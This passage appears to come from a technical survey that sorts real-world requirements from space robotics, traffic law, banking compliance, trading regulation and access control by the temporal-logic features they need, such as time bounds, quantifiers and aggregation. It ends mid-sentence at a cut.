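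In *Trace-Checking Signal-based Temporal Properties*, Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2020) formalised the requirements for a small ship-tracking satellite built by the company LuxSpace. They designed a language with ready-made constructs for spikes, oscillations and the other shapes, and it could express 98 of the 101 requirements. They describe it as considerably more expressive than STL. Their checker reached a verdict within two hours in about 87% of cases.

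### Requirements written in NASA's FRET

Since 2019, researchers have formalised several new collections with the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which NASA develops. An engineer writes a requirement in a restricted form of English, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, review four projects that used it:

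| System | Requirements formalised | Time limits and quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 42 | A naming convention stands in for "all sensors" |
| Lung ventilator | 121 of 142 | 9 requirements use a duration, as in "after 15 minutes" |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 7 needed extra variables in place of quantifiers |
| Robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages | 20 | No durations |

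FRET has no quantifiers, and the researchers write that quantifiers would have been "incredibly useful" for the engine and rover requirements. But an engine has a fixed set of sensors, and the rover moves on a grid of known size. If the quantifiers range only over fixed lists like these, the requirements do not belong in the quantified class.

The engine controller also shows how a formal requirement can hide the signal properties it depends on. The controller's objectives include keeping settling time, overshoot and steady-state error within limits, even when sensors fail. One FRET requirement states that, under sensor faults and while tracking the pilot's commands, the controller shall satisfy *controlObjectives*. That single atom stands in for the kind of properties that were difficult to express in STL. The study can correctly report that FRET expressed all 42 engine requirements, but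 someone still has to define the atom, which is the hard part.

*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) extends the earlier robot catalogue to space missions. The paper formalises 116 requirements from 14 sources on systems such as the Mars rover Perseverance, the Mercury mission BepiColombo and Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the International Space Station. Existing patterns fitted 41 requirements, and variants of them fitted another 52. Five new patterns accounted for 18, most of them about a mission moving from one phase to the next. Only two requirements were probabilistic. All the new patterns are plain LTL, though many of the atoms that fill them compare numbers. For example, a landing system starts taking pictures at an altitude of 4.2 km.

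Some of the simplicity comes from the translation, which can leave out timing. Int-Ball2, another flying robot on the station, finds its position with a camera. If camera positioning "remains unavailable for an extended period", the robot must rotate in place until it recognises its surroundings. In the FRET version, it must rotate whenever positioning is unavailable, with no waiting period. An instrument on Perseverance needs periodic checks, but the formal requirement leaves the schedule to a variable, *timetocheck*. A requirement can also fit a template and still be wrong. For an aircraft with two sets of pilot controls, the catalogue formalises "at least one side shall be the pilot flying side" as *PilotFlying* ≤ 1 and "at most one side" as *PilotFlying* ≥ 1. The two formulas appear to be swapped.

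Etumi and colleagues also asked five experts from universities, industry and space agencies about the new patterns. Several wanted quantifiers for swarms and satellite constellations. They pointed out that a robot might be allowed to enter a forbidden zone briefly, which requires a time limit, and that real requirements usually involve uncertainty. The published requirements contain little of this. Five experts are a small panel, but their comments are consistent with the details omitted in translation, and both suggest that the 116 formulas understate what engineers need.

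### Probabilistic requirements

Some collections consist mainly of requirements with a probability in them. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added probabilities to FRET and tested the new version on 391 requirements. It could express 334 of them, or 85%:

| Source | Requirements | Expressible in FRET |
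|---|---|---|
| An earlier survey of industrial requirements | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite that survey | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark set | 38 | 30 |
| An aviation project at the company RTX | 21 | 21 |

Mavridou and colleagues describe all 391 requirements as publicly available, but the RTX requirements came directly from an industrial partner. Without them, the total is 313 of 370, still 85%.

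The 57 failures result from gaps in FRET's restricted English. The researchers had admitted only requirements that fit PCTL*, a logic that allows any LTL formula inside a probability operator, so the logic could express every one of them. By the breakdown for each source, 49 failures involve time intervals, a time-bounded "until" or nested temporal operators, and 8 involve one probability inside another. (The paper's own summary puts the first group at 44.) A typical failure is the requirement that a network of queues should have less than a 10% chance of filling up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now:

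P<0.1 [F[0.5, 2] full]

FRET's time intervals have to start at zero, so it cannot state this one.

Mavridou and colleagues left out properties with "rewards", which add up a quantity such as cost or energy over a run, so these 391 requirements cannot show how often engineers need sums. QUARTET, a newer catalogue of robot missions, uses a version of PCTL that includes rewards. The 391 requirements also cannot show how common probabilistic requirements are, because the researchers searched specifically for them.

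### Twelve requirements sorted

The table below sorts twelve requirements from these studies into the classes from the previous section. This selection illustrates the classes but can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

| Requirement | Source | Class | What a monitor stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot visits a location at most three times | Menghi and colleagues | Purely propositional | Three bits |
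| Astrobee stops when it detects an obstacle | Etumi and colleagues | Purely propositional | Nothing |
| An aircraft stays at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically from an intruder | Etumi and colleagues | Pointwise data | Nothing |
| If several Astrobees are active, the control station displays all their positions | Etumi and colleagues | Pointwise data | Nothing |
| The satellite's beta angle stays between −90° and +90° | Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues | Pointwise data | Nothing |
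| The sun sensor's current overshoots 3,650 µA by at most 50 µA | Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues | Pointwise data | Nothing |
| The satellite goes from one safe-mode status to the next within 20 minutes | Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues | Time-bounded | The time of the first status |
| A ventilator that has been off for more than 15 minutes does not resume | Farrell and colleagues | Time-bounded | The time it went off |
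| Int-Ball2 rotates after losing its position for an extended period | Etumi and colleagues | Time-bounded, once someone fixes the period | The time of the loss |
| The sun sensor's current rises monotonically to 3,650 µA | Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues | Cross-step comparison | The previous value |
| The satellite's velocity oscillates by at most 8,000 km/h, with a period of at most 180 minutes | Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues | Cross-step comparison and time-bounded | The latest peak and trough, with their times |
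| An aircraft strays more than 8 m from the taxiway's centre with probability at most 0.001 | Etumi and colleagues | Pointwise data, inside a probability | Nothing for one run, but one run cannot settle it |

Two requirements on the same sensor belong to different classes. The overshoot limit compares the current with a constant, 3,700 µA, because the target is known in advance. The monotonic-rise requirement compares each value with the previous one. It resembles the earlier requirement that x never decreases and at some point equals 2. However, if "reaching" 3,650 µA means "at least 3,650 µA", a current that jumps past the target has still reached it.

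None of the twelve belongs to the quantified or aggregated class. The control station's rule mentions "all" the Astrobees, but code can check it at a single moment by comparing the display with the list of active robots. Etumi and colleagues give a similar example for swarms, in which every robot must stay in contact with every other. If each event lists the robots and their current links, checking this rule requires no memory of earlier events, however large the swarm. First-order temporal logic is needed when the monitor must follow individual robots over time, for example when new robots keep joining the swarm and any robot that loses contact must return to base before it moves on.

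## What do traffic rules for automated driving need?

Cars join and leave motorway traffic as robots do a swarm, so traffic law is a good place to look for requirements that need quantifiers. It also contains many distances, speeds and time limits. Most of the researchers below start from the German road traffic regulations (StVO) or from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty that many national codes follow.

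### Temporal formulas and the predicates inside them

A formalised traffic rule has two layers. The upper layer is a temporal formula, usually short, with operators such as "always", "until" or "within three seconds". The lower layer consists of atoms, which are predicates about particular vehicles, such as *same_lane(a, b)*. Code uses positions, speeds and a map to compute whether each atom is true. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote the rules with abstract atoms and then defined each atom precisely.

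For example, the StVO forbids drivers to speed up while another vehicle overtakes them. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, write this in plain LTL:

G((right(i, j) ∧ near(i, j)) → ¬acc(i))

If vehicle i is to the right of vehicle j and near it, i must not accelerate. In the evaluation, "near" means closer than 3 m, and "accelerate" means to speed up at more than 0.5 m/s². The statute compares a driver's speed with an earlier speed, which would be a cross-step comparison. Measuring acceleration instead makes the atom pointwise but changes the rule a little. A driver who accelerates at 0.4 m/s² for ten seconds gains 14 km/h without violating the formula.

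Much of right of way fits in a lookup table. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) gives each approach to a junction a number. Going straight on along a priority road scores 5, an approach without signs 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. The predicate *has_priority* compares two of these numbers, and the temporal formula contains only the result.

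Predicates can also hide counting. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, defines a car as in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are driving at 10 km/h or less. The count concerns a single moment, so the monitor doesn't have to store anything.

Most of the work is in the lower layer. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022) points out that a program can run an MTL formula only if it can calculate the atomic propositions. Automatic translation tends to help with the upper layer. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) prompts large language models to turn traffic rules into MTL. In one worked example in the prompt, "will not exceed the speed limit of the lane" becomes *keep_lane_speed_limit(ego)*, a name that someone still has to define. The upper layer can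 also be wrong. In another example, the rule says that a car must signal for t seconds before overtaking, but under the paper's definition of the operator, the formula requires the signal only at some moment in those t seconds.

### How large is a safe distance?

The StVO requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The Vienna Convention has a similar rule but doesn't define the required distance. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) therefore supplies a definition with a formal proof. Rizaldi and Immler published an updated version of the machine-checked proof in February 2026.

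The basic calculation compares the stopping positions of the automated car, called "ego" in this literature, and the car in front, the leader. Their speeds are vₑ and vₗ, their strongest braking rates are bₑ and bₗ, and ego's reaction time is t.

1. The leader brakes as hard as it can. It takes vₗ/bₗ seconds to stop, at an average speed of vₗ/2, so it travels vₗ²/(2bₗ).
2. Ego keeps its speed during the reaction time and travels vₑt.
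3. Ego then brakes as hard as it can and travels another vₑ²/(2bₑ).

To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must exceed the difference between the two stopping distances:

gap > vₑt + vₑ²/(2bₑ) − vₗ²/(2bₗ)

Maierhofer and colleagues use this formula for German motorways, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for other vehicles. If the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the vehicle ahead at 20 m/s, the required gap is 9 + 45 − 19 = 35 m. If both drive at 30 m/s, it is 11.1 m.

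The formula relies on the leader being able to brake at least as hard as ego. In that case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. Suppose ego drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the leader drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, ego needs 45 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the formula would allow any gap. But the gap shrinks by 8.3 m before ego slows to the leader's speed, so ego would hit the leader if the initial gap were smaller than that.

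Both speeds appear squared, which takes the condition beyond linear arithmetic. This is easiest to see with a stationary obstacle, for which the required gap is 0.3v + v²/20:

| Ego's speed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8 m |
| 20 m/s | 26 m |
| 30 m/s | 54 m |

A formula of linear arithmetic can divide the possible speeds and gaps only along finitely many straight lines, so no such formula, however long, can match this curve exactly. But a formula can come close. A straight line between the last two rows gives a required gap of 40 m at 25 m/s, where the exact value is 38.75 m, and this excess of 1.25 m is the largest between those rows.

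A monitor can treat the condition as pointwise data, even with the squares, because the condition uses only values from the current step. Verification and synthesis need either the linear approximation or real arithmetic with multiplication, which is decidable but takes a lot of computation.

The temporal part of the rule comes from an exception. If another car cuts in 5 m ahead, ego is suddenly too close through no fault of its own. Maierhofer and colleagues give ego three seconds from the start of the manoeuvre to restore the distance. In simplified form:

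G((same_lane(ego, o) ∧ ahead(o, ego) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] starts_cut_in(o)) → safe_distance(ego, o))

Esterle and colleagues formalise the same duty without the exception, as G *sd-front* ("always keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead"). Their version is simpler, but it isn't realisable in traffic where other drivers can cut in at will.

### The same law in different logics

| Source | Traffic rules formalised | Logic | Additions to LTL over plain propositions |
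|---|---|---|---|
| Esterle and colleagues | 6 for dual carriageways | LTL | None in the formulas |
| Maierhofer and colleagues (2020) | 9 for motorways | MTL | Time bounds |
| Maierhofer and colleagues (2022) | 5 for intersections | MTL | Time bounds |
| Schwammberger and Alves | 3 for UK junctions | A spatial logic with timed automata | Adjacent stretches of road, lengths, quantifiers over road users |
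| Wang and colleagues | 2, plus 7 rules of physics | Traffic Scenario Logic | Quantifiers over cars, lanes and relative positions |

Of the two MTL papers, the one on intersections uses time bounds much more. Seven of the nine motorway rules have "always" as their only temporal operator, and only the safe-distance rule has a time bound. Four of the five intersection rules have one. For example, a car must remain stopped at a stop sign for three seconds. Three rules about giving way require the ego vehicle not to endanger the other vehicle, which includes staying out of the area where their paths cross if the other vehicle will be there within a second.

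Maierhofer and colleagues chose MTL for the intersection rules because LTL "cannot model a duration". That is true in continuous time, but their monitor works on discrete samples. At ten samples per second, an LTL formula could express three seconds by listing 30 steps. MTL's time bound is therefore a convenience here, though a considerable one, because the LTL formula would have to change with the sampling rate.

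The stop-sign rule also depends on the length of the trace. When ego passes the line, the formula checks whether ego has *ever* stood in front of a stop line for three seconds. On a drive past two stop signs, a proper stop at the first would satisfy the formula at the second, even if ego didn't stop there. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that each scenario contains a single intersection. A formula for longer drives could require that ego has stopped since it last passed a stop line, without any further addition to the logic.

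Passing on the right shows how much the choice of predicates affects which temporal operators a rule needs. Esterle and colleagues describe a sequence in which the ego vehicle is behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it. Their formula needs "next" and nested "until" operators. Maierhofer and colleagues forbid the ego vehicle from driving faster than a vehicle alongside it on the left, which takes only "always" and a speed comparison. A driver who briefly goes faster on the right and then drops back violates the second version but not the first.

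Both versions allow for dense traffic but again define it differently. Esterle and colleagues count traffic as dense if at least eight vehicles are within 20 m. Maierhofer and colleagues require at least three slow vehicles in the lane to the left, and let the ego vehicle drive at most 20 km/h faster than them.

Several groups have also used STL. In 2019, Aréchiga wrote an STL formula for the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of careful driving that is not based on any country's law. STL is convenient here because its robustness value can be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the required distance.

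Spatial logics move some of the geometry out of the predicates and into the formula. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, formalise rules 170 to 172 of the UK Highway Code, three of its 14 rules on road junctions. An earlier LTL version had a single atom for "there is a safe gap at the junction". The spatial version describes three adjacent stretches of road:

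(ego's car, not yet on the crossing) ⌢ (free lane) ⌢ (free crossing space at least as long as *size*)

The symbol ⌢, called "chop", joins neighbouring stretches. The logic has no temporal operators, so the researchers express the order of events with automata that use these formulas as conditions. A follow-up, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), adds clocks to the automata for rules 170 and 171. It leaves *size* undefined because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes, so the formula describes the layout of a safe gap but not how large the gap must be.

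*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these logics, which divides a highway into a grid. Its formulas can name vehicles, refer to neighbouring cells and store a position for later. The formula for "ego stays where it is for one step" stores ego's cell and checks that ego is still in it at the next step. This is a cross-step comparison, but on the 5 × 3 grid in the paper's examples, LTL could express the same rule by listing the 15 possible positions. The paper tests the logic on scenarios such as overtaking and driving in a platoon, not on a set of laws.

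No larger recent rule set seems to have replaced the German ones. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) both still cite the motorway rules of 2020 and the intersection rules of 2022.

### Is "every other vehicle" a real quantifier?

Maierhofer and colleagues write several rules as formulas about the ego vehicle and one other vehicle, *o*, and state separately that each rule applies to every other vehicle within sensor range. The formulas have no quantifier. A monitor runs one copy of a rule's formula for each vehicle.

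Whether this amounts to first-order temporal logic depends on what the rule has to remember about *o*. The nine motorway rules divide as follows:

- Two concern only ego: the speed limits, and the ban on U-turns and reversing.
- Five involve other vehicles, but only at the current moment. For example, ego may not stop unless it is in congestion or the vehicle ahead is standing still.
- Two follow a particular vehicle over time. One is the safe-distance rule, with its exception for a car that has recently cut in. The other concerns a car that is about to join from an access ramp.

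For the first seven, a program can loop through the vehicles it currently detects and then discard its data on them. The last two have a temporal operator inside the scope of "for every vehicle", the same form as rule D, which allows refunds only to accounts that have paid.

But the safe-distance rule needs much less memory than rule D, because the traffic monitor can delete a cut-in after three seconds, while the refund monitor must keep every account permanently. The number of cars in view is also limited. If the sensors reach 200 m in each direction, three lanes of 5 m cars parked bumper to bumper would hold 240. A monitor could therefore have 240 numbered slots, assign each detected car to a free one and check a finite conjunction over the slots. A slot becomes free again once its car has left view and the three seconds have passed.

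This only works if the tracking software recognises a car when it reappears. If a car cuts in, disappears behind a truck for half a second and returns with a new identity, the monitor loses the record of the cut-in and reports ego for following too closely. A lost identity can also hide a violation of the rule against passing on the right, because the monitor treats the passing car as a new car once it is in front. Replacing the quantifier with slots doesn't remove this problem, and neither would using a first-order logic, because its variables also rely on stable identities.

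The access-ramp rule raises a different difficulty because it depends on future events. Ego may not move into the right-hand lane if a car ahead on the ramp will *eventually* join the motorway. A live monitor can't determine this in advance, so the violation may become detectable only when the other driver merges, after ego has already changed lanes. The formula also has no end point. Read literally, once it applies to ego in another lane, it bans ego from the right-hand lane for the rest of the trace. This matters little for the few-second recordings the researchers used, but a rule for a whole journey would need an "until" to end the ban.

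Maierhofer and colleagues account for vehicles that ego cannot see at all by limiting ego's speed so that it can stop within its field of view. This worst-case limit applies only to ego, so the rule does not need to refer to the unseen vehicles. Their intersection rules assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

Verification and scenario generation usually fix the vehicles in advance. A formula in *Traffic Scenario Logic* (Wang, Xu and Ji, 2024) can state, for all cars and lanes, that no two different cars may be side by side in the same lane. Every scenario has a fixed list of cars and lanes, so the rule can be expanded into propositional conditions. With ten cars and three lanes, there are 45 pairs of cars and therefore 135 conditions. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) ranks the vehicles at a junction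 and writes "avoid every vehicle of higher priority" directly as a finite list in LTL. A proof for three vehicles does not automatically cover a fourth, so a claim about any number of vehicles needs a real quantifier or a separate argument that more vehicles make no difference.

Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, found quantifiers in only a few of the papers they surveyed. This fits the motorway rules, most of which need no memory of individual vehicles. But the finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because papers often put "for every other vehicle" in the text around a formula, where a count of logics would not include it.

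### Vague standards

Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to "watch out for road users". Schwammberger and Alves note that it doesn't specify where or when, and interpret it as a check for whether the ego vehicle's planned path crosses anyone else's. That is a reasonable substitute, but a driver could pass this check without watching. A general duty of "reasonable care" is even harder to formalise, because it covers situations that nobody has described yet. In the classes used here, such a standard is not formalisable until someone chooses a definition, and time bounds, arithmetic or quantifiers do not help with that choice.

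The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, and German court rulings have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used the one for trucks. They had no legal figure for "dense traffic" and set that threshold themselves. They also found that the StVO gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way but requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends, and does not specify which rule takes precedence. A more expressive logic could state both rules but would not resolve the conflict between them.

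Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. They think precise rules now make sense because automated cars record their surroundings. Someone still has to choose the numbers in those rules, and that choice can determine whether a car complies. If two cars are driving 20 m apart at 108 km/h, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds gives a required gap of 11.1 m, so the second car complies. Esterle and colleagues use a reaction time of one second. With the same braking rates, that would raise the required gap to 32.1 m, so the same car would violate the rule.

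Recorded traffic doesn't show which numbers are right. Even with the shorter reaction time, only 63% of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked kept a safe distance, and 37% obeyed all the motorway rules tested. Esterle and colleagues found that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. Either many people drive illegally, or these predicates are stricter than the law as courts apply it.

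## What do financial and access-control policies need?

Only two of the nine motorway rules had to follow a particular vehicle over time. Banking rules often have to do something similar, because they link several payments by the same customer. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, tested a monitor on four compliance policies for a bank. All four apply when a customer transfers more than $2,000:

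- P1: The bank must report the transfer within three time units.
- P2: The customer may not make another transfer above $2,000 in the next three time units.
- P3: The customer may not make any other transfer until the bank has reported this one.
- P4: The bank must report this transfer and any others that the customer makes in the next six time units, each within three time units.

(P2 follows the paper's formula. The paper's description in words has the bank reporting the later transfers instead, which is closer to P4.)

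### Why the customer and the transfer are both variables

Write trans(c, t, a) for "customer c makes transfer number t, for amount a". With W for "weak until", as in the robot patterns, P3 is:

G ∀c ∀t ∀a ((trans(c, t, a) ∧ a > 2000) → ((∀t₂ ∀a₂ (trans(c, t₂, a₂) → t₂ = t)) W report(t)))

Until the bank reports transfer t, customer c can make no transfer other than t. The rule needs the condition t₂ = t because the "until" starts at the step of the large transfer, so without the condition the rule would forbid the transfer that triggers it.

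Here is a short trace with two customers:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alice transfers $5,000 (number 41) |
| 1 | Bob transfers $3,000 (number 42) |
| 2 | The bank reports number 42 |
| 3 | Alice transfers $20 (number 43) |

Alice's second transfer violates P3 because the bank has not reported transfer number 41. Bob has not violated P3. If the formula didn't mention the customer, an unreported transfer would block everybody, so Bob's transfer at step 1 would count as a violation. If the formula kept the customer but accepted a report on any transfer, the report on Bob's transfer would allow Alice's transfer at step 3.

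P4 also needs both variables, the customer and the transfer number. P1 needs only the transfer number, since its formula never uses the customer again, and P2 needs only the customer. New customers and transfer numbers keep appearing, so all four policies belong to the quantified class. P1, P2 and P4 are also time-bounded. The $2,000 threshold is pointwise data.

But these policies don't need the full power of "for every" and "there is". Basin and colleagues use a "freeze" quantifier, which copies a value from the current event into a variable, much as STL* does for signals. Each event has one customer, one transfer number and one amount, so "for every customer in this event" and "some customer in this event" mean the same thing.

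The researchers also ran propositional versions of the policies. For P1 this is:

G((transaction ∧ suspicious) → F[0, 3] report)

The propositional monitor was several orders of magnitude faster, but it checks a weaker rule. If Alice and Bob each transfer $5,000 and the bank reports only Bob's transfer, that one report satisfies the formula for both transfers.

### Adding up withdrawals

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) combines quantifiers over data with the time bounds of MTL. *Maris* (2025) describes a system of the same name that enforces privacy policies among cooperating AI agents. The system uses MFOTL for rules such as requiring a database query in the hour before an outreach message. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extends MFOTL with operators for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums.

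In this logic, each step of a trace is a small database with a timestamp. For example, the predicate withdraw(u, a) has a table of the users and amounts for which it holds at that step. The monitor works through a formula from the inside out and computes a table for each part. To check rule D (refunds only to accounts that have paid), it would take the accounts that receive a refund at the current step, remove those that have paid so far, and output any that remain as violations.

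The tables have to be finite, so the monitor accepts only part of the language. Bauer and colleagues proved that, for first-order temporal logic in general, no algorithm can always determine whether a violation is already inevitable.

The main example in the 2015 paper is a limit of $10,000 on each user's withdrawals in any 31 days:

G ∀u ∀s ([SUMₐ a. O[0, 31 days) withdraw(u, a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10,000)

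The part in square brackets works like a database query:

1. O[0, 31 days) withdraw(u, a) collects the users and amounts from the last 31 days.
2. The u after the semicolon groups the rows by user.
3. SUMₐ adds up the amounts in each group and calls the result s.

The rest of the formula compares s with the limit.

This version can compute the wrong total because a table in first-order logic is a set, so it can't contain the same row twice. If Bob withdraws $500 every day for 31 days, the table has a single row for Bob and $500, and the sum is $500 instead of $15,500. Basin and colleagues point out this problem and add each withdrawal's timestamp to its row, so that withdrawals made at different times get separate rows. Two equal withdrawals by Bob with the same timestamp would still merge, so a unique transaction number is safer.

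SQL, the standard database language, avoids the problem by keeping duplicate rows. Doing the same in the logic is difficult, because someone would have to decide how many times a row satisfies "A or B" if it satisfies A twice and B three times. Three and five are both defensible, and some choices break ordinary laws of logic.

The 2015 paper formalises five more fraud policies, some of which are much harder to replace with a running total:

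- The $10,000 limit applies only while a flag is on.
- Each user sets their own limit.
- A user's largest withdrawal in the last week is at most twice their average over 91 days.
- Users make at most 150 withdrawals each in 31 days, on average across all users.
- A user has at most five "peaks" in 31 days, where a peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the user's average over that period.

The first two need the operator "since". The flag's condition is ¬limit_off(u) S limit_on(u), meaning that the user switched the limit on at some point and has not switched it off since. One stored bit per user is enough for this part.

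To enforce the policy on peaks, a monitor must keep the individual amounts. If a user makes three withdrawals of $100, the average is $100 and none is a peak. After nine more withdrawals of $20, the average is $40 and all three earlier withdrawals become peaks. A monitor that kept only the number of peaks, the total and the number of withdrawals could not detect this change.

Payment products often track running totals outside the rule that uses them. In Privy's crypto-wallet documentation, *Stateful policies*, a developer first defines an "aggregation", such as the sum of transfers to each recipient over a rolling 24 hours. The policy then refers to that sum by an identifier and compares it with a limit. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a similar cap on everything that leaves a wallet in 24 hours, but a transaction above the cap triggers a request for a second authentication.

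The aggregation still has to specify which transfers count, how to group them and how far back to look, as the square brackets do in the formula. Both products therefore need aggregation, whether or not their policy languages include it.

### Rules for automated trading

Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they go out. The duties on credit, prices and order sizes appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, also covers who may trade and what happens after a trade. The duties sort as follows:

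| Duty | Class | What a monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an order whose price or size is outside set limits | Pointwise data | Nothing |
| Reject orders that exceed price or size limits over a short period | Aggregated | Recent orders with their times |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Quantified and time-bounded, once someone defines "duplicate" | Recent orders |
| Keep each customer's total within a credit threshold | Aggregated | Orders and positions, by customer |
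| Reject an order from someone who may not trade that security | Pointwise data | Nothing beyond the list of restrictions |
| Give access only to approved people and accounts | Pointwise data | Nothing beyond the list of approvals |
| Send surveillance staff an immediate report of each executed trade | Quantified and time-bounded, once someone defines "immediate" | Trades that still await a report |
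| Reject an order that fails any legal requirement that applies before entry | Not formalisable until someone lists the requirements | Depends on the list |

The duty to report executed trades has the same form as P1. A price limit is pointwise if it is a fixed number or if the order record includes the current market price. If the last traded price has to be taken from an earlier step, checking the limit requires a cross-step comparison.

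The broker Matrix Executions (2022) has published the calculations behind its controls. It multiplies the price by the number of shares to get the value of an order, and rejects any order above a maximum value. As with the squared speeds in the safe-distance rule, a monitor can easily do this multiplication, but verification and synthesis need nonlinear arithmetic.

Matrix Executions also limits each account's total for the day, which includes positions and open orders. If a customer cancels an open order, the monitor should subtract the order's value from the total. The monitor must therefore store more than one number per customer, unless the cancellation message repeats the order's value.

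EU law has similar controls. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on the number of messages a firm sends. The value and volume limits are pointwise, while a message limit over a moving time window is aggregated. The regulation also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member re-enables it. The throttle needs a stored counter that staff can reset.

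None of these formulas determines whether the limits are sensible. Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds, so a broker with a credit limit of $1 trillion per customer could satisfy the formula while breaking the law. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, lists unreasonable credit limits and aggregate daily limits among firms' failings. It also criticizes firms that exempt certain types of order from their price checks. Such an exemption narrows the condition before the arrow in the formula, so the firm's monitor can report full compliance without checking the exempt orders.

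### Collections and relations in access control

Access-control policies decide whether a request may go ahead. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) uses two public collections of these policies to test the rule language of a prototype that checks AI agents' plans. One is the policy library of Gatekeeper, which checks proposed changes to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The other is a set of example policies for Cedar, a language for stating who may do what to which resource.

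The prototype's original rules compared one field with a constant, optionally under a condition. Chernov then added quantifiers over the items in a collection, tests for membership in a list, and a negated match operator.

| | Gatekeeper | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the collection | 49 templates | 35 statements |
| What the policies use | 45 quantify, 19 aggregate | 24 compare attributes of two entities |
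| Fit the original rules | 3 | Not reported |
| Fit the extended rules | 28 | 8 |

At least 15 of the Gatekeeper templates must both quantify and aggregate, because 45 and 19 add up to 15 more than 49. A typical template requires every container (a packaged program) in a proposed change to come from an approved repository:

∀c ∈ containers: repository(c) ∈ approved

The original rules could not express this because they had no way to refer to each container in turn. The 21 templates that still didn't fit after the extension need either aggregation, such as adding up resources, or general regular expressions.

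A first run also showed why variables matter even within one request. The prototype agreed with the Gatekeeper library's own verdicts in 37 of 42 cases, and all five errors concerned exemptions. A change is unacceptable if some container has special privileges and *that same container* is not exempt:

∃c (privileged(c) ∧ ¬exempt(c))

The prototype could not link the exemption to the container it was checking. For example, if a change has one container that is privileged and exempt and another that is neither, the formula accepts the change. A rule that looks for a privileged container and then separately for a non-exempt one would reject it. After Chernov added conditions on individual items, the prototype agreed in all 42 cases.

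Cedar's policies are harder to express in this rule language because they often relate two entities. "Employees may read documents from their own department" compares the employee's department with the document's, and neither is a constant. Chernov did not add support for such comparisons because that would take a full expression language.

### Why the counts differ from those in robotics

Menghi and colleagues' patterns covered most robot requirements, while Chernov's original rules covered 3 of 49 templates. But Menghi and colleagues studied temporal formulas and took their atoms as given, while Chernov studied the conditions inside the atoms.

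Most access-control policies have almost nothing in the temporal layer. They judge a single request, so the formula around them is simply:

G(request → acceptable)

Menghi and colleagues' method would fit every policy of this kind into one very simple pattern. But Chernov's rules have no temporal operators, so they could express rule A (no refund before approval) only if other software recorded the approval.

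Looping over the containers in a proposed change, adding up their memory and comparing two departments all require only the information in the current request. These conditions are therefore pointwise data, like the count of slow vehicles in the motorway rules, and they require much less expressiveness from a temporal logic than P3 or the 31-day limit on withdrawals.

A policy that mentions time may not need temporal operators. On Cedar's streaming-service example, Chernov's prototype disagreed with Cedar on 3 of 81 requests. Cedar allowed all three under a statement that depends on the time. If the current time is part of the request, comparing it with a release date is just another pointwise test.

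Access-control systems can also avoid temporal operators by storing history as an attribute. Chernov mentions segregation of duties, which typically means that the person who requests a payment may not approve it. In first-order temporal logic this is:

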